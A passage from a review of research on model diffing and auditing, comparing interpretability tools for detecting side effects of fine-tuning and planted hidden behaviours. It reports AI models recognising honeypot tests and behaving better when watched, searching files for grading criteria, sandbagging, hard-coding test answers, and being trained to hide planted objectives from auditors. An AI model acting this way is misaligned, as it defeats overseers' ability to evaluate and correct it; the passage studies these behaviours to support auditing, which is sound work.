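where $h_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the output of the original weights, $\Delta h$ is what fine-tuning added, and $A_1$, $A_2$ and $B$ are learned matrices. The adapter can therefore use the difference between the models directly. When the researchers gave it the sum of the two parts instead, it did worse on new models and new categories.

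The table shows how often each method gave the correct label ("safer", "unchanged" or "riskier"). The probe is an ordinary classifier trained on the fine-tuned model's activations.

| Test | Base model | Always giving the most common training answer | Probe | Standard adapter | New adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | Qwen | 64.6% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| New models, familiar categories | Gemma | 53.7% | 50.9% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
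| Familiar models, new categories | Qwen | 43.7% | 64.8% | 62.1% | 66.9% |
| Familiar models, new categories | Gemma | 45.0% | 64.7% | 60.9% | 61.2% |
| New models, new categories | Qwen | 48.4% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| New models, new categories | Gemma | 51.0% | 47.1% | 43.6% | 51.9% |

The last two rows are closest to the search for an unexpected side effect. In them, the new adapter was better than always giving the same answer by only 8 points for Qwen and 1 point for Gemma. These tests cover 12 Qwen models and 9 Gemma models in four categories, and with only 48 and 36 combinations, the standard error is about 7 or 8 points, so even the Qwen result could be luck. The adapters do seem to detect real shifts when either the model or the category was in their training data.

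Without an adapter, the fine-tuned models did worse than random guessing, partly because answers that didn't contain exactly one of the expected labels counted as wrong. Asking a model how fine-tuning changed it is therefore not a substitute for testing it.

Unlike a probe, an adapter can write a report of what changed. These reports matched descriptions based on the models' actual replies better than reports the fine-tuned models wrote without an adapter, and the new adapter did better overall than the standard one. But the questions still name the category, and the adapter is trained on benchmark results. A report on cyberattacks could give an auditor useful detail about weaker refusals, but it would not reveal that the model had also become more flattering.

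## Comparisons of models fine-tuned for actual use

When researchers deliberately train a behaviour into a model, they know what a comparison should find. They don't know this in advance for a model fine-tuned for ordinary use, so they need to check any internal difference separately against the model's behaviour. Not every study did this, and only some found a previously unknown side effect.

### Concepts that only one of the models has

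*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) compares Google's chat model Gemma 2 9B with a version fine-tuned with SimPO, a kind of preference training similar to DPO. The goal was to explain why the SimPO version scores 20 points higher on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes. When the site adjusts for the style of the replies, the overall lead shrinks to 15 points, and a 10-point lead in maths becomes a 12-point deficit.

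A BatchTopK crosscoder trained on the two chat models found no latents exclusive to either. The researchers therefore trained two more crosscoders, each comparing one chat model with the raw pre-trained Gemma. These found 113 latents specific to the original chat model and 92 specific to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus described the latents and sorted them into seven classes. The last column below is worked out from the published shares, which fit totals of 112 and 89 latents:

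| Class | Share, original | Share, SimPO | Reported change | Number of latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages and style | 6.25% | 8.99% | +43.8% | 7 and 8 |
| Safety and moderation | 16.07% | 21.35% | +32.8% | 18 and 19 |
| Information processing | 16.96% | 17.98% | +6.0% | 19 and 16 |
| Format and structure | 10.71% | 11.24% | +4.9% | 12 and 10 |
| Interaction with users | 14.29% | 12.36% | −13.5% | 16 and 11 |
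| Specialised skills, such as code and maths | 28.57% | 23.60% | −17.4% | 32 and 21 |
| Error handling | 6.25% | 4.49% | −28.1% | 7 and 4 |

The counts make the percentages much less impressive. The 32.8% gain in safety is a difference between 18 latents and 19, and the gap between the two shares is only about one standard error. The paper's most striking figures, which are for narrower categories, are a 151.7% rise for instruction-following, consistent with one latent becoming two, and a 68.5% fall for detecting hallucinations, consistent with a drop from four latents to one. The two sets of latents also come from separately trained crosscoders, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training.

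Boughorbel and colleagues checked the counts only against LMArena scores, and the two agree only in part. The extra language latents fit the higher scores in German and Chinese, but scores in Japanese and Korean fell. There were fewer latents for code and maths, yet the coding score rose with or without the adjustment for style. Instruction-following had the largest rise in latents but one of the smallest rises in score. The main text reports no test of whether the SimPO version hallucinates more, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't establish causes. The study therefore suggests explanations for known score differences and one possible unknown side effect, increased hallucination, which an ordinary benchmark could have tested.

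Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, checked their findings more thoroughly. They compared models from different developers, because a new release often has a new architecture and no close predecessor. Their crosscoder has a dedicated group of latents for each model and a shared group $S$. Leaving out the learned constants, it rebuilds the activations of models $A$ and $B$ as

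$$\hat h^{A} = \sum_{i\in S\cup I_A} z_i\,d_i^{A} \qquad \hat h^{B} = \sum_{i\in S\cup I_B} z_i\,d_i^{B}$$

where $I_A$ and $I_B$ are the dedicated groups. A latent in $I_A$ can't help to rebuild model $B$'s activations, so training has no reason to turn it into a shared concept. On artificial activations with known concepts, this design found more of the exclusive ones than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it generally also produced more false positives.

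The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. They picked out latents whose automatic descriptions looked concerning and then steered with them:

| Latent | Model | When amplified | When suppressed | Expected beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen and DeepSeek | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship | Yes |
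| American exceptionalism | Llama | Claims of American superiority | No clear effect | Yes |
| Refusal over copyright | GPT-OSS | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe | Attempts the request, but mostly makes the text up | No |

To check that a latent belonged to only one model, the researchers trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations and used it to convert the latent's direction from one model to the other. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction, and Claude rated how similar the effects were. All the latents in the table got the maximum score for exclusivity. The party-alignment latent in Qwen appeared in all five crosscoders trained with different settings or random seeds. The American latent appeared in four, and narrower latents about subjects such as Taiwan and Hong Kong appeared in only two or three.

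The copyright latent revealed a behaviour the researchers didn't know about in advance, but it may not be a side effect, because OpenAI could have trained the model to refuse such requests. The undocumented formatting changes that Kempf and colleagues found in a Gemini preview, using only its replies, may also have been intended. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of their exclusive latents didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. In preliminary experiments, their method worked poorly for comparing a base model with its own fine-tuned version, which is the comparison that matters most for finding side effects.

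### Existing concepts used in new ways

Boughorbel and colleagues may have found no exclusive latents in their direct comparison because fine-tuning mostly changes when a model uses concepts it already has. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They trained sparse autoencoders on the pre-trained models, using ordinary text, and then used these autoencoders to reconstruct the activations of the chat versions.

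The measure was the share of variation in activations that the autoencoder failed to explain. Switching from ordinary text to chat text raised this share by about 5%, while switching from the pre-trained model to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%. Autoencoders trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones.

Good reconstruction could simply mean that chat training had barely changed the activations. The researchers therefore looked at the 13% to 17% of tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. For each of these tokens, they compared the set of latents active in the pre-trained model, $F_{\mathrm{pre}}$, with the set active in the chat model, $F_{\mathrm{chat}}$:

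$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{|F_{\mathrm{pre}}\cap F_{\mathrm{chat}}|}{|F_{\mathrm{pre}}\cup F_{\mathrm{chat}}|}$$

This ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. Since 100 latents are active for each activation, the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them. The autoencoder's error on the chat activations was 30% to 70% of the squared difference between the two models' activations, so it evidently captured part of the change using a dictionary learned beforehand.

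The refusal experiment used Gemma 2 2B. The researchers subtracted the chat model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones to get a direction that controls refusals. They then tried to rebuild this direction from 64 latents in the pre-trained model's dictionary. They chose the latents that harmful requests activated most, measured in the chat model in one version and in the pre-trained model in the other.

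| Where the latents were most active | Similarity to the refusal direction | Safe replies to harmful requests after removing the rebuilt direction | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | About 10% | About 50% |
| Pre-trained model | 0.34 | About 70% | Under 5% |

Only five latents were in both sets. Chat training seems to have taught the model to use a different group of existing concepts in response to harmful requests. This explains a known and intended behaviour. Chat training may also have added new concepts, because a similarity of 0.51 leaves about 74% of the direction's squared length unexplained.

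The result is still a problem for methods that search only for new latents, because they could classify the latents behind refusal as shared and ignore them. They would also have few latents to examine, since the better crosscoder in the Gemma 2 2B chat-tuning study labelled very few as chat-only. Galichin and colleagues recommend tracking how the use of existing latents changes.

A standard crosscoder can't do this directly, because it computes one set of activities for both models together. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, found a way around the problem. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own solutions, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of a stronger teacher. The researchers trained a crosscoder on three models: the student before distillation, the student afterwards and the teacher. To read one version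 $s$ of the student on its own, they put its activation in both student slots:

$$z_s = \mathrm{enc}(h_s,\; h_s,\; h_{\mathrm{teacher}})$$

The teacher's activation is the same each time, so any difference between $z_{\mathrm{before}}$ and $z_{\mathrm{after}}$ comes from the student. In three experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter student, no latent that had been active at least ten times disappeared, and no new ones appeared. For 98.2% to 99.6% of the frequently used latents, the frequency of activation changed by less than 20%. In one experiment, a latent for the word "Wait" became active 35% less often, which brought the student very close to its teacher. But in another, distillation barely changed the student's predictions, so the lack of new latents there is weak evidence.

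Yu and colleagues also tested whether such small changes matter. Distillation works better if the student first gets some supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions. They measured how this warm-up changed the student's use of its latents, then imposed the same change on a student trained without it. Average accuracy on maths competitions rose from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the warmed-up student's 21.9%. When they shuffled which latents changed, accuracy was 15.9%.

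That experiment explains a known benefit rather than finding a side effect. It is still useful to an auditor because it shows that many small changes in how a model uses shared concepts can together affect performance. The size of the gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 6 points.

**A security model with a hidden weakness.** Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, found a case where reuse had a harmful side effect. Fetterman compared Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a security model built from Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama's chat version at deciding whether a computer script is malicious. The security model did better on scripts in their usual form. But when Fetterman rewrote malicious scripts without changing what they did, the security model missed some of them, while Llama missed none in the same sets.

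Fetterman disabled attention heads, or replaced their outputs with those they produced on other scripts, to find out which heads the model's decision depended on. The security model relied on a small group of heads inherited from Llama. Fine-tuning had given these heads more specific associations with the usual wording of malicious scripts, so the model now relied on different evidence. Tests on scripts like those in the training data wouldn't reveal this, because the usual wording is a good clue in such scripts.

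The comparison also revealed a warning sign before Fetterman rewrote any scripts. Removing suspicious terms from ordinary malicious scripts should make a model less confident that they are malicious. For one family of commands, Llama did become less confident, but the security model became more confident. That family was later found to be one of the weak points, although rewriting also exposed failures elsewhere. This is a better example of discovery than the refusal or distillation studies, because the internal comparison helped locate a weakness that standard evaluation had missed. However, Fetterman already suspected this general kind of failure, so the search was directed, and the evidence comes from a single pair of models.

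### Side effects predicted from preference data

The clearest discoveries come from the interpretability company Goodfire, which studied the open training data of Ai2, the institute behind the Olmo models. Ai2's preference dataset, Dolci, has about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that runs these replies through a model before preference training. The method uses a sparse autoencoder to find which latents are more active on the preferred replies, and statistical tests to separate real differences from chance. It therefore compares one model's representations of two sets of text, rather than two models' representations of the same text.

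The method can predict side effects because preference training rewards everything that preferred replies tend to have in common. The ideal result of the usual training objective is

$$\pi_*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the probability of reply $y$ to prompt $x$ before training, $\pi_*$ the probability afterwards, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and replies with links earn 0.2 more reward than equally good replies without them. Training then aims to make the replies with links $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely relative to the others, whether or not the links are real.

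Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) reports that the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what the models went on to learn (an $R^2$ of 0.9). The company then trained models on the data and found four side effects:

- **Weaker safeguards.** The models complied more often with harmful requests presented as fiction or as hypothetical questions.
- **Invented links.** They gave more links when asked for resources on sensitive topics, and almost all the links were made up.
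- **Flattery about physics.** They praised users for nonsensical or pseudo-profound ideas about physics.
- **Odd fan fiction.** They became enthusiastic about writing stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

In its September 2026 account of the work, Ai2 describes the weaker safeguards as a known problem that researchers would test for. The method explained part of this problem by tracing it to pairs in which the preferred reply complied and the rejected one refused. Training on a corrected dataset kept the general gains without the loss of safety. Nobody had thought to test for the fan fiction. Goodfire found it in the data, and the trained model then behaved as predicted, so this is a real discovery of an unknown side effect, though a minor one.

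The flattery is a more serious example of a change that an average can hide. Goodfire expected preference training to increase sycophancy overall, but its evaluations showed roughly no overall change. The increase was confined to unusual contexts. A different test might have detected a larger increase. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3 7B more than doubled during preference training, mostly because of one of the two kinds of pairs in the data. The two studies used different tests and may have used different models, so their results don't directly conflict. But the second study detected a large change without comparing internal representations.

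As a check, Goodfire also planted a behaviour by adding mentions of goblins to some of the training replies. This led a model to mention goblins in about half its answers to unrelated questions. Goodfire used the method to identify the cause, and changing the data or the training greatly reduced the mentions. The accidental side effects were harder to fix, and Goodfire only partly reduced the invented links and the flattery about physics.

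Other work on Olmo models supports the general approach. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that safety-related values became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during preference training. Activation differences on the preference data predicted the changes in values fairly well (rank correlation 0.741) without any training. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied an earlier model, Olmo 2 7B, whose compliance with harmful requests rose sharply after preference training, but only when the prompt also contained a distractor. The researchers matched the change in activations to individual training examples, then edited the dataset and retrained the model to check that they had found the cause.

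This kind of tracing may not work for every fine-tune. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, researchers took a supervised dataset of 25,000 examples for Olmo 3, removed the examples that seemed most responsible for various behaviours, and retrained the model. Many of the behaviours did not depend on a small number of examples. Fan fiction about fish comes from a distinctive cluster of examples that is easy to remove, whereas a friendlier tone could come from almost the whole dataset.

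Goodfire's method requires the preference data, so an outside auditor with only the two models' weights can't use it. Goodfire, which sells the tool, argues that having a language model read the dataset would only produce guesses about what training will teach. Its post doesn't test the two approaches against each other, and a language model might well also find a cluster of stories about dying fish.

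### Checks on Claude before release

Anthropic has published comparisons of models' internal representations in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder that researchers trained partway through fine-tuning and used to compare an early version of the model with the final one. They ran both versions on several sets of text and ranked the autoencoder's latents by how much their average activity had increased.

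Many of the test prompts were honeypots, artificial scenarios that tempt a model to do something unethical. On one set of these, the latent that had increased most represented fake or suspicious content. Latents for fictional content and machine-generated text were also among the top ten on some of the tests. This suggested that the model had become better at recognising that a scenario was not real. Anthropic already knew that the model had begun to mention more often that it was being tested, but the comparison raised the possibility that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

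Steering supported this explanation. On 100 honeypot prompts, the final model never took a misaligned action, and more than 80% of the time it said that it was being tested. The researchers suppressed 14 directions connected with fiction or testing, one at a time, including the four latents they had highlighted in the comparison. This reduced the remarks about testing and, for some directions, raised the rate of misaligned actions to at most 8% or 9%. Suppressing ten random latents caused no misaligned actions. Even the highest rate was below the 11% for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, so recognising the tests probably explains only part of the improvement. In the early version, the four latents also only weakly predicted which replies would be misaligned.

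The latents changed very little on documents like those used in pre-training. They changed a lot on random chat questions, but mostly because of the conversation format. An auditor who used only general text would probably have missed the change in how the model represented tests.

Anthropic also amplified the difference in logits between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and earlier versions. The amplified model was noticeably blunt, for example when it corrected a user's mistake. The researchers think this bluntness came from training against sycophancy and could turn into rudeness if developers took that training too far. Later models show hints of the same side effect. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that a latent for blunt speech became much more active during training. In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor but slightly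 more likely to be discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Nobody has shown that the latent predicted the later behaviour, but a developer could use such a clue to decide what to test next.

On several honeypot tests, latents for storytelling became more active in Claude Opus 4.5, while some latents for harmful content became less active. Anthropic suggests that the model may have come to treat the scenarios as fiction or role-play, but says the significance of these changes is unclear.

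In 2026, Anthropic monitored latents in Claude Mythos Preview during reinforcement learning and flagged conversations in which selected latents were unusually active. This uncovered specific incidents, such as the model searching a computer's files for the criteria used to grade its work. Anthropic also studied why some early versions of the model took overly aggressive actions. It traced some of this behaviour to training data that had rewarded it, but found it hard to link the changes during fine-tuning to more general mechanisms inside the model. Many of the behaviours were already present in the pre-trained model.

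## Whether planted behaviours are a fair test

Most of the successes described so far come from models with planted behaviours. Researchers plant behaviours because they rarely know what side effects an ordinary fine-tune has had. If a method finds nothing suspicious in an ordinary fine-tune, it may have failed, or there may have been nothing to find. When researchers have planted a behaviour, they can count how often a method finds it. But planting may leave traces that real side effects don't, and a method that relies on those traces would do well on the test but badly in practice.

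### Blind audits

In a blind audit, or auditing game, the auditors don't know what behaviour another group has planted. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 using their model with false beliefs about reward models. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from those reward models. Three of the four teams identified this objective, and inspecting sparse autoencoder latents was one of the techniques that helped.

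Kocher and colleagues describe a game with a worse result, from *Auditing games for sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025). The game had five models: two that deliberately underperformed on certain tasks and three harmless decoys. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

Human audits are slow, and people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an auditing agent in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They trained four versions of the model for each behaviour, 56 in total. Half the models learned from conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, and half from 40,000 invented documents that describe it.

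All 56 models were then trained further not to confess. Half had supervised fine-tuning on replies that reveal nothing. The other half were trained with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from separate good and bad examples, so they also learned from confessions as examples of what not to write.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most experiments it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it listed ten predictions, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

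The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tools used a helper model to write many varied inputs and collect the tested model's responses, without examining its internals. Success rose to 58.0% when the tested model had to continue raw text with no chat formatting, 53.2% when it had to write the user's side of a conversation, and 51.6% when it had to finish a reply whose first words the tool supplied. Without the helper, the same three techniques gave no improvement over ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well.

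Five tools did look inside: two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, Logit Lens, and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the models:

| Source of the planted behaviour | Training not to confess | Average change in success with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
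| Documents | Supervised | +6.7 points |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Supervised | Less than 1 point |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

The four groups are the same size, so overall the internal tools made almost no difference. Steering towards honesty did much of the harm. The agent succeeded only 22.3% of the time with it, because the steered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have. Judging by the published figures, the other four tools averaged about three points better than ordinary chat. The researchers had also tuned their tools on 12 of the models that had supervised training, which may partly explain the better results in those two groups.

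Internal tools helped a lot with some behaviours. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with the activation oracle and 15 with two of the helper-model tools. With another model, the sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, a good clue that the model cheats by hard-coding the answers to tests. But the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Some of the poor results therefore reflect the agent's limits, and a stronger agent might get more out of the same evidence.

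The scoring is generous, since a successful run can include nine wrong predictions. Every model also has a planted behaviour, so AuditBench doesn't measure how often a tool would raise a false alarm about a harmless fine-tune. More importantly for model diffing, all five internal tools examine only the fine-tuned model, without subtracting the base model's activations.

The planting method also seems to have made tools that don't use the models' internals look more effective than they otherwise would. Raw-text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time on document-trained models with supervised training not to confess. Those models had learned their behaviour from raw text, so the tool prompted them to produce something close to their training data. Similarly, the conversation-trained model that favoured Anthropic researchers revealed its behaviour by inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.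 On the conversation-trained models with KTO, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

### Diluting the training data

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which introduced the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), includes a warning about planted behaviours. ADL reads the average activation difference on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues mixed as many as 80,000 ordinary web documents into a fixed set of 40,000 synthetic documents about a false fact. Adding one web document for every ten synthetic ones weakened the trace considerably. At a ratio of one to one, no agent averaged above 2, the grade for roughly identifying the topic. Without mixing, the agent with ADL reached that grade on 91% of the models.

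Mixing can also weaken the planted belief, which complicates the result. Minder and colleagues measured belief with multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a test in which the model reads a true and a false account of the world and decides which is more likely. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace disappeared at the lowest level of mixing, but the belief score also fell, so there was less of a belief to detect. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the belief weakened much less while the trace faded, though some relevant tokens remained in the Qwen model even at the highest level of mixing.

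Minder and colleagues also looked at fine-tuned models that nobody had designed as tests. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace, while the narrower training used to adapt vision-language models to a particular domain left a partial one. Readable traces therefore seem to come mainly from narrow fine-tuning, and they recommend that people who build test models mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the planted behaviour.

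AuditBench's results are consistent with this, though it wasn't designed to test it. The training data for its conversation-trained models included one ordinary conversation for every demonstration. The researchers describe no such mixing for the document-trained models, which were easier to audit. The two groups also differ in other ways, so mixing may not be the reason.

### Equally strong behaviours that are not equally readable

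Suppose one model mentions submarines in 90% of its replies about the military, and another, trained by a different method, does so in 30%. If a tool that examines internal representations detects the behaviour only in the first model, the reason may be that the behaviour is more frequent there, rather than the training method. To show that the method matters, researchers need to compare models that show the behaviour equally often.

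Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *The Model Organism Lottery*, using three harmless behaviours: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes when discussing food, and bringing up submarines when discussing the military. They used seven methods to train 61 models from two small base models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Six of the methods were supervised training on conversations, supervised training on documents, and DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data.

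The seventh method, "integrated" DPO, changes part of OLMo 2's public preference data to fit the planted behaviour, then repeats the model's original preference training on the altered data. The model picks up the behaviour along with everything else it learns at that stage, as it might pick up a real side effect.

The researchers define the quirk expression rate of a model $M$ as

$$\mathrm{QER}(M) = \frac{\text{number of replies that show the behaviour}}{\text{number of replies to prompts that should trigger it}}$$

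The learning rate and the amount of data were adjusted until the versions of each behaviour appeared at similar rates on one set of prompts. On a second set, the rates for nearly all the versions were within 6 percentage points of the rate for the integrated one. The exceptions were the OLMo models trained on documents about cakes, whose rates were slightly lower.

Equal rates on trigger prompts aren't enough, because a behaviour could also leak into other subjects, where it would be easy to catch. A model might, for example, bring up submarines when discussing gardening. The researchers therefore measured how often the behaviour appeared on prompts that shouldn't trigger it, and found an average of 0.14% and a maximum of 1%. They also found that a language model could rarely guess the behaviour from replies to unrelated prompts. It guessed fairly well for the OLMo submarine models trained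 on documents, so the researchers left these and their Gemma counterparts out of the main results.

Even after this matching, the activation oracle's success varied widely. The researchers also created 96 distilled models, or students, by training each from a clean model on the replies of another model, its teacher. The student and teacher always came from different base models, because a student with the same base can pick up its teacher's traits through seemingly unrelated data, as the cat-loving model did from number sequences. The researchers aimed to match each student's expression rate to its teacher's.

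| Models | How often the oracle's answers revealed the behaviour |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of conversation-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO teachers | 5.6% |

A tool's score can depend as much on how the researchers planted the behaviour as on how good the tool is. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that distilled models are harder to read because they are trained only on the teacher model's replies, where the behaviour appears as part of the teacher's normal style, and not on the unnatural text that researchers write to plant it.

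No method was consistently the easiest to read, and the ranking changed with the behaviour, the tool and sometimes the base model. Regenerating the submarine data by a different procedure also made the behaviour harder to read, even though it appeared just as often. Shuffling the order of the training data had little effect, which suggests that these differences aren't just noise, though the researchers only had the resources to check this for the cake models.

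Szablewski and colleagues' results on mixing disagree with those of Minder and colleagues. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the behaviour clearly harder to read in two cases, clearly easier in two, and about the same in four. With Logit Lens, mixing made the behaviour harder to read somewhat more often than easier. The results may differ because Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the behaviour constant, while Minder and colleagues kept the amount of planted data constant and let the belief weaken. This can't be the whole explanation, since the trace also faded in models that mostly kept the belief. The two studies also used different tools and planted different kinds of behaviour.

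The matching equalises how often a behaviour appears, but not how emphatic it is, and the researchers acknowledge that small differences in leakage remain. They also didn't train the same behaviour at several different rates, so nobody knows how much a gap of 6 points affects readability, though a gap that small seems unlikely to explain the difference between 41.1% and 5.6%. More seriously, we may learn little about deception in much larger models by studying one-billion-parameter models that favour Italian food.

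### Damage as well as behaviour

Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that affect the test. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose that researchers check three things before they use a planted-behaviour model:

- **Behaviour.** The model should show the behaviour when the trigger is present and not when it is absent.
- **General ability.** It should know about as much as the base model, measured with MMLU, and chat about as well, measured with MT-Bench, a test in which a language model grades replies.
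- **Naturalness.** A judge shouldn't be able to tell the model's reasoning on school maths problems from the base model's, and ADL shouldn't return words about the planted behaviour.

All 11 earlier studies in the review measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but only four measured general knowledge and none fully reported general chat ability. The review's table may give slightly too little credit to AuditBench, which does include a check for damage to instruction-following.

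Wang and colleagues found serious damage when they applied the checks to 80 published models with hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models' reasoning scored 46.7% as high as the base model's for naturalness. One model, trained to answer with a single "yes" or "no", gave no explanation when asked for one. An auditor might fail with such a model because it no longer gives explanations, not because the behaviour is subtle.

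Damage to a model can make a planted behaviour harder to find. Among 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues, Logit Lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Tests on unrealistic models may therefore underestimate how well a tool works, as well as overestimate it.

Wang and colleagues also trained their own models, versions of Llama 3.1 8B with biases in answering medical questions. One picks rheumatoid arthritis too readily when the patient is a woman, another prefers aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third prefers low doses for Asian patients. To check the behaviour, the researchers compare

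$$r = \frac{\text{biased answers}}{\text{cases with the trigger}} \qquad r_c = \frac{\text{biased answers}}{\text{cases without the trigger}}$$

A good test model has a high $r$ and a low $r_c$. If both are high, the model has learned to give the same kind of answer to everyone.

These models suggest that narrow training does not always leave a readable trace. They learned only which answer to choose, from data about a single bias, yet ADL returned almost no words about that bias, even when no other data was mixed in. Adding chat data made the models' written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of their reasoning contained bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the base model. Mixing can therefore replace one artificial trace with another, and Wang and colleagues advise against it unless there is a specific reason.

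They recommend DPO over supervised fine-tuning, followed by moving the weights part of the way back to the base model:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\mathrm{base}} + q\,W_{\mathrm{planted}}$$

At $q = 1$ the fine-tuned model is unchanged, and at $q = 0$ it is the base model. In one model with the age bias, lowering $q$ to 0.8 left the rate of biased answers about the same and restored some of the lost medical accuracy. At 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak for the model to count as a successful plant.

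It is less clear whether passing these checks makes a test fairer. In the medical models, how the checks related to readability varied by bias. Race-biased models with better medical accuracy were easier to read, while gender-biased models with better chat ability were harder to read. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues don't claim causation.

The checks also treat closeness to the base model as a sign of realism, but real fine-tuning sometimes causes severe damage, such as the collapse in medical knowledge after unlearning in the MNEME study. A test set without any damaged models would omit this kind of side effect.

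### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools that examine models' internals on odd behaviours that had not been planted. They ran models on real chat prompts and had another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flag anything unexpected in the replies. An agent then edited the prompts to find out what had caused the unexpected behaviour.

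In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that picks a random number, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. The code had parameters called "max" and "min", but "max" wasn't the highest number the code could return. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, so the names had evidently caused the misreading.

Thousands of such experiments provide known answers without planting. The researchers gave a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it had changed it by at most 15. The predictor had either the conversation alone or also one of three tools: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which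 describes activations in sentences.

None of the tools improved the predictions. This was true for both main models tested and for predictors from three companies. Having another model tune the prompts and settings overnight didn't help either.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with planted behaviours to how much the relevant concepts stand out in the activations. When a model hides a secret word, its activations represent that word even in conversations where nobody has mentioned it, so an agent can look for concepts that don't belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as a parameter name, so its presence in the activations is unsurprising. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but the natural-language autoencoder's output stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit had a real effect.

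The contrast may be less sharp than the paper suggests. Karvonen and colleagues write that such tools clearly helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours, but in AuditBench the tools helped only with some kinds of model. The paper's task also differs from a search for side effects, because the predictor is given the odd behaviour and a possible cause, while an auditor usually has neither. The tools are also applied to a single model, with no version from before fine-tuning for comparison.

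Karvonen and colleagues considered whether internal tools might be more useful for suggesting explanations than for testing them. They looked at four published cases in which researchers had used a natural-language autoencoder to find a possible explanation for a model's odd behaviour. According to the paper, Claude Opus could guess each explanation from a description of the behaviour alone. That weakens the case for the tool, but in these cases too, someone had to notice the behaviour first.

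### Harder tests and narrow fine-tunes

Researchers can make planted tests harder by distilling from a DPO-trained teacher. This produces models at least as hard to read as those from integrated DPO, without repeating a whole stage of training. They can also add a penalty like the one Petrowitsch and colleagues used, which kept their models close to the base model whenever the trigger was absent. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models that were trained in several ways but express the planted behaviour at matched rates.

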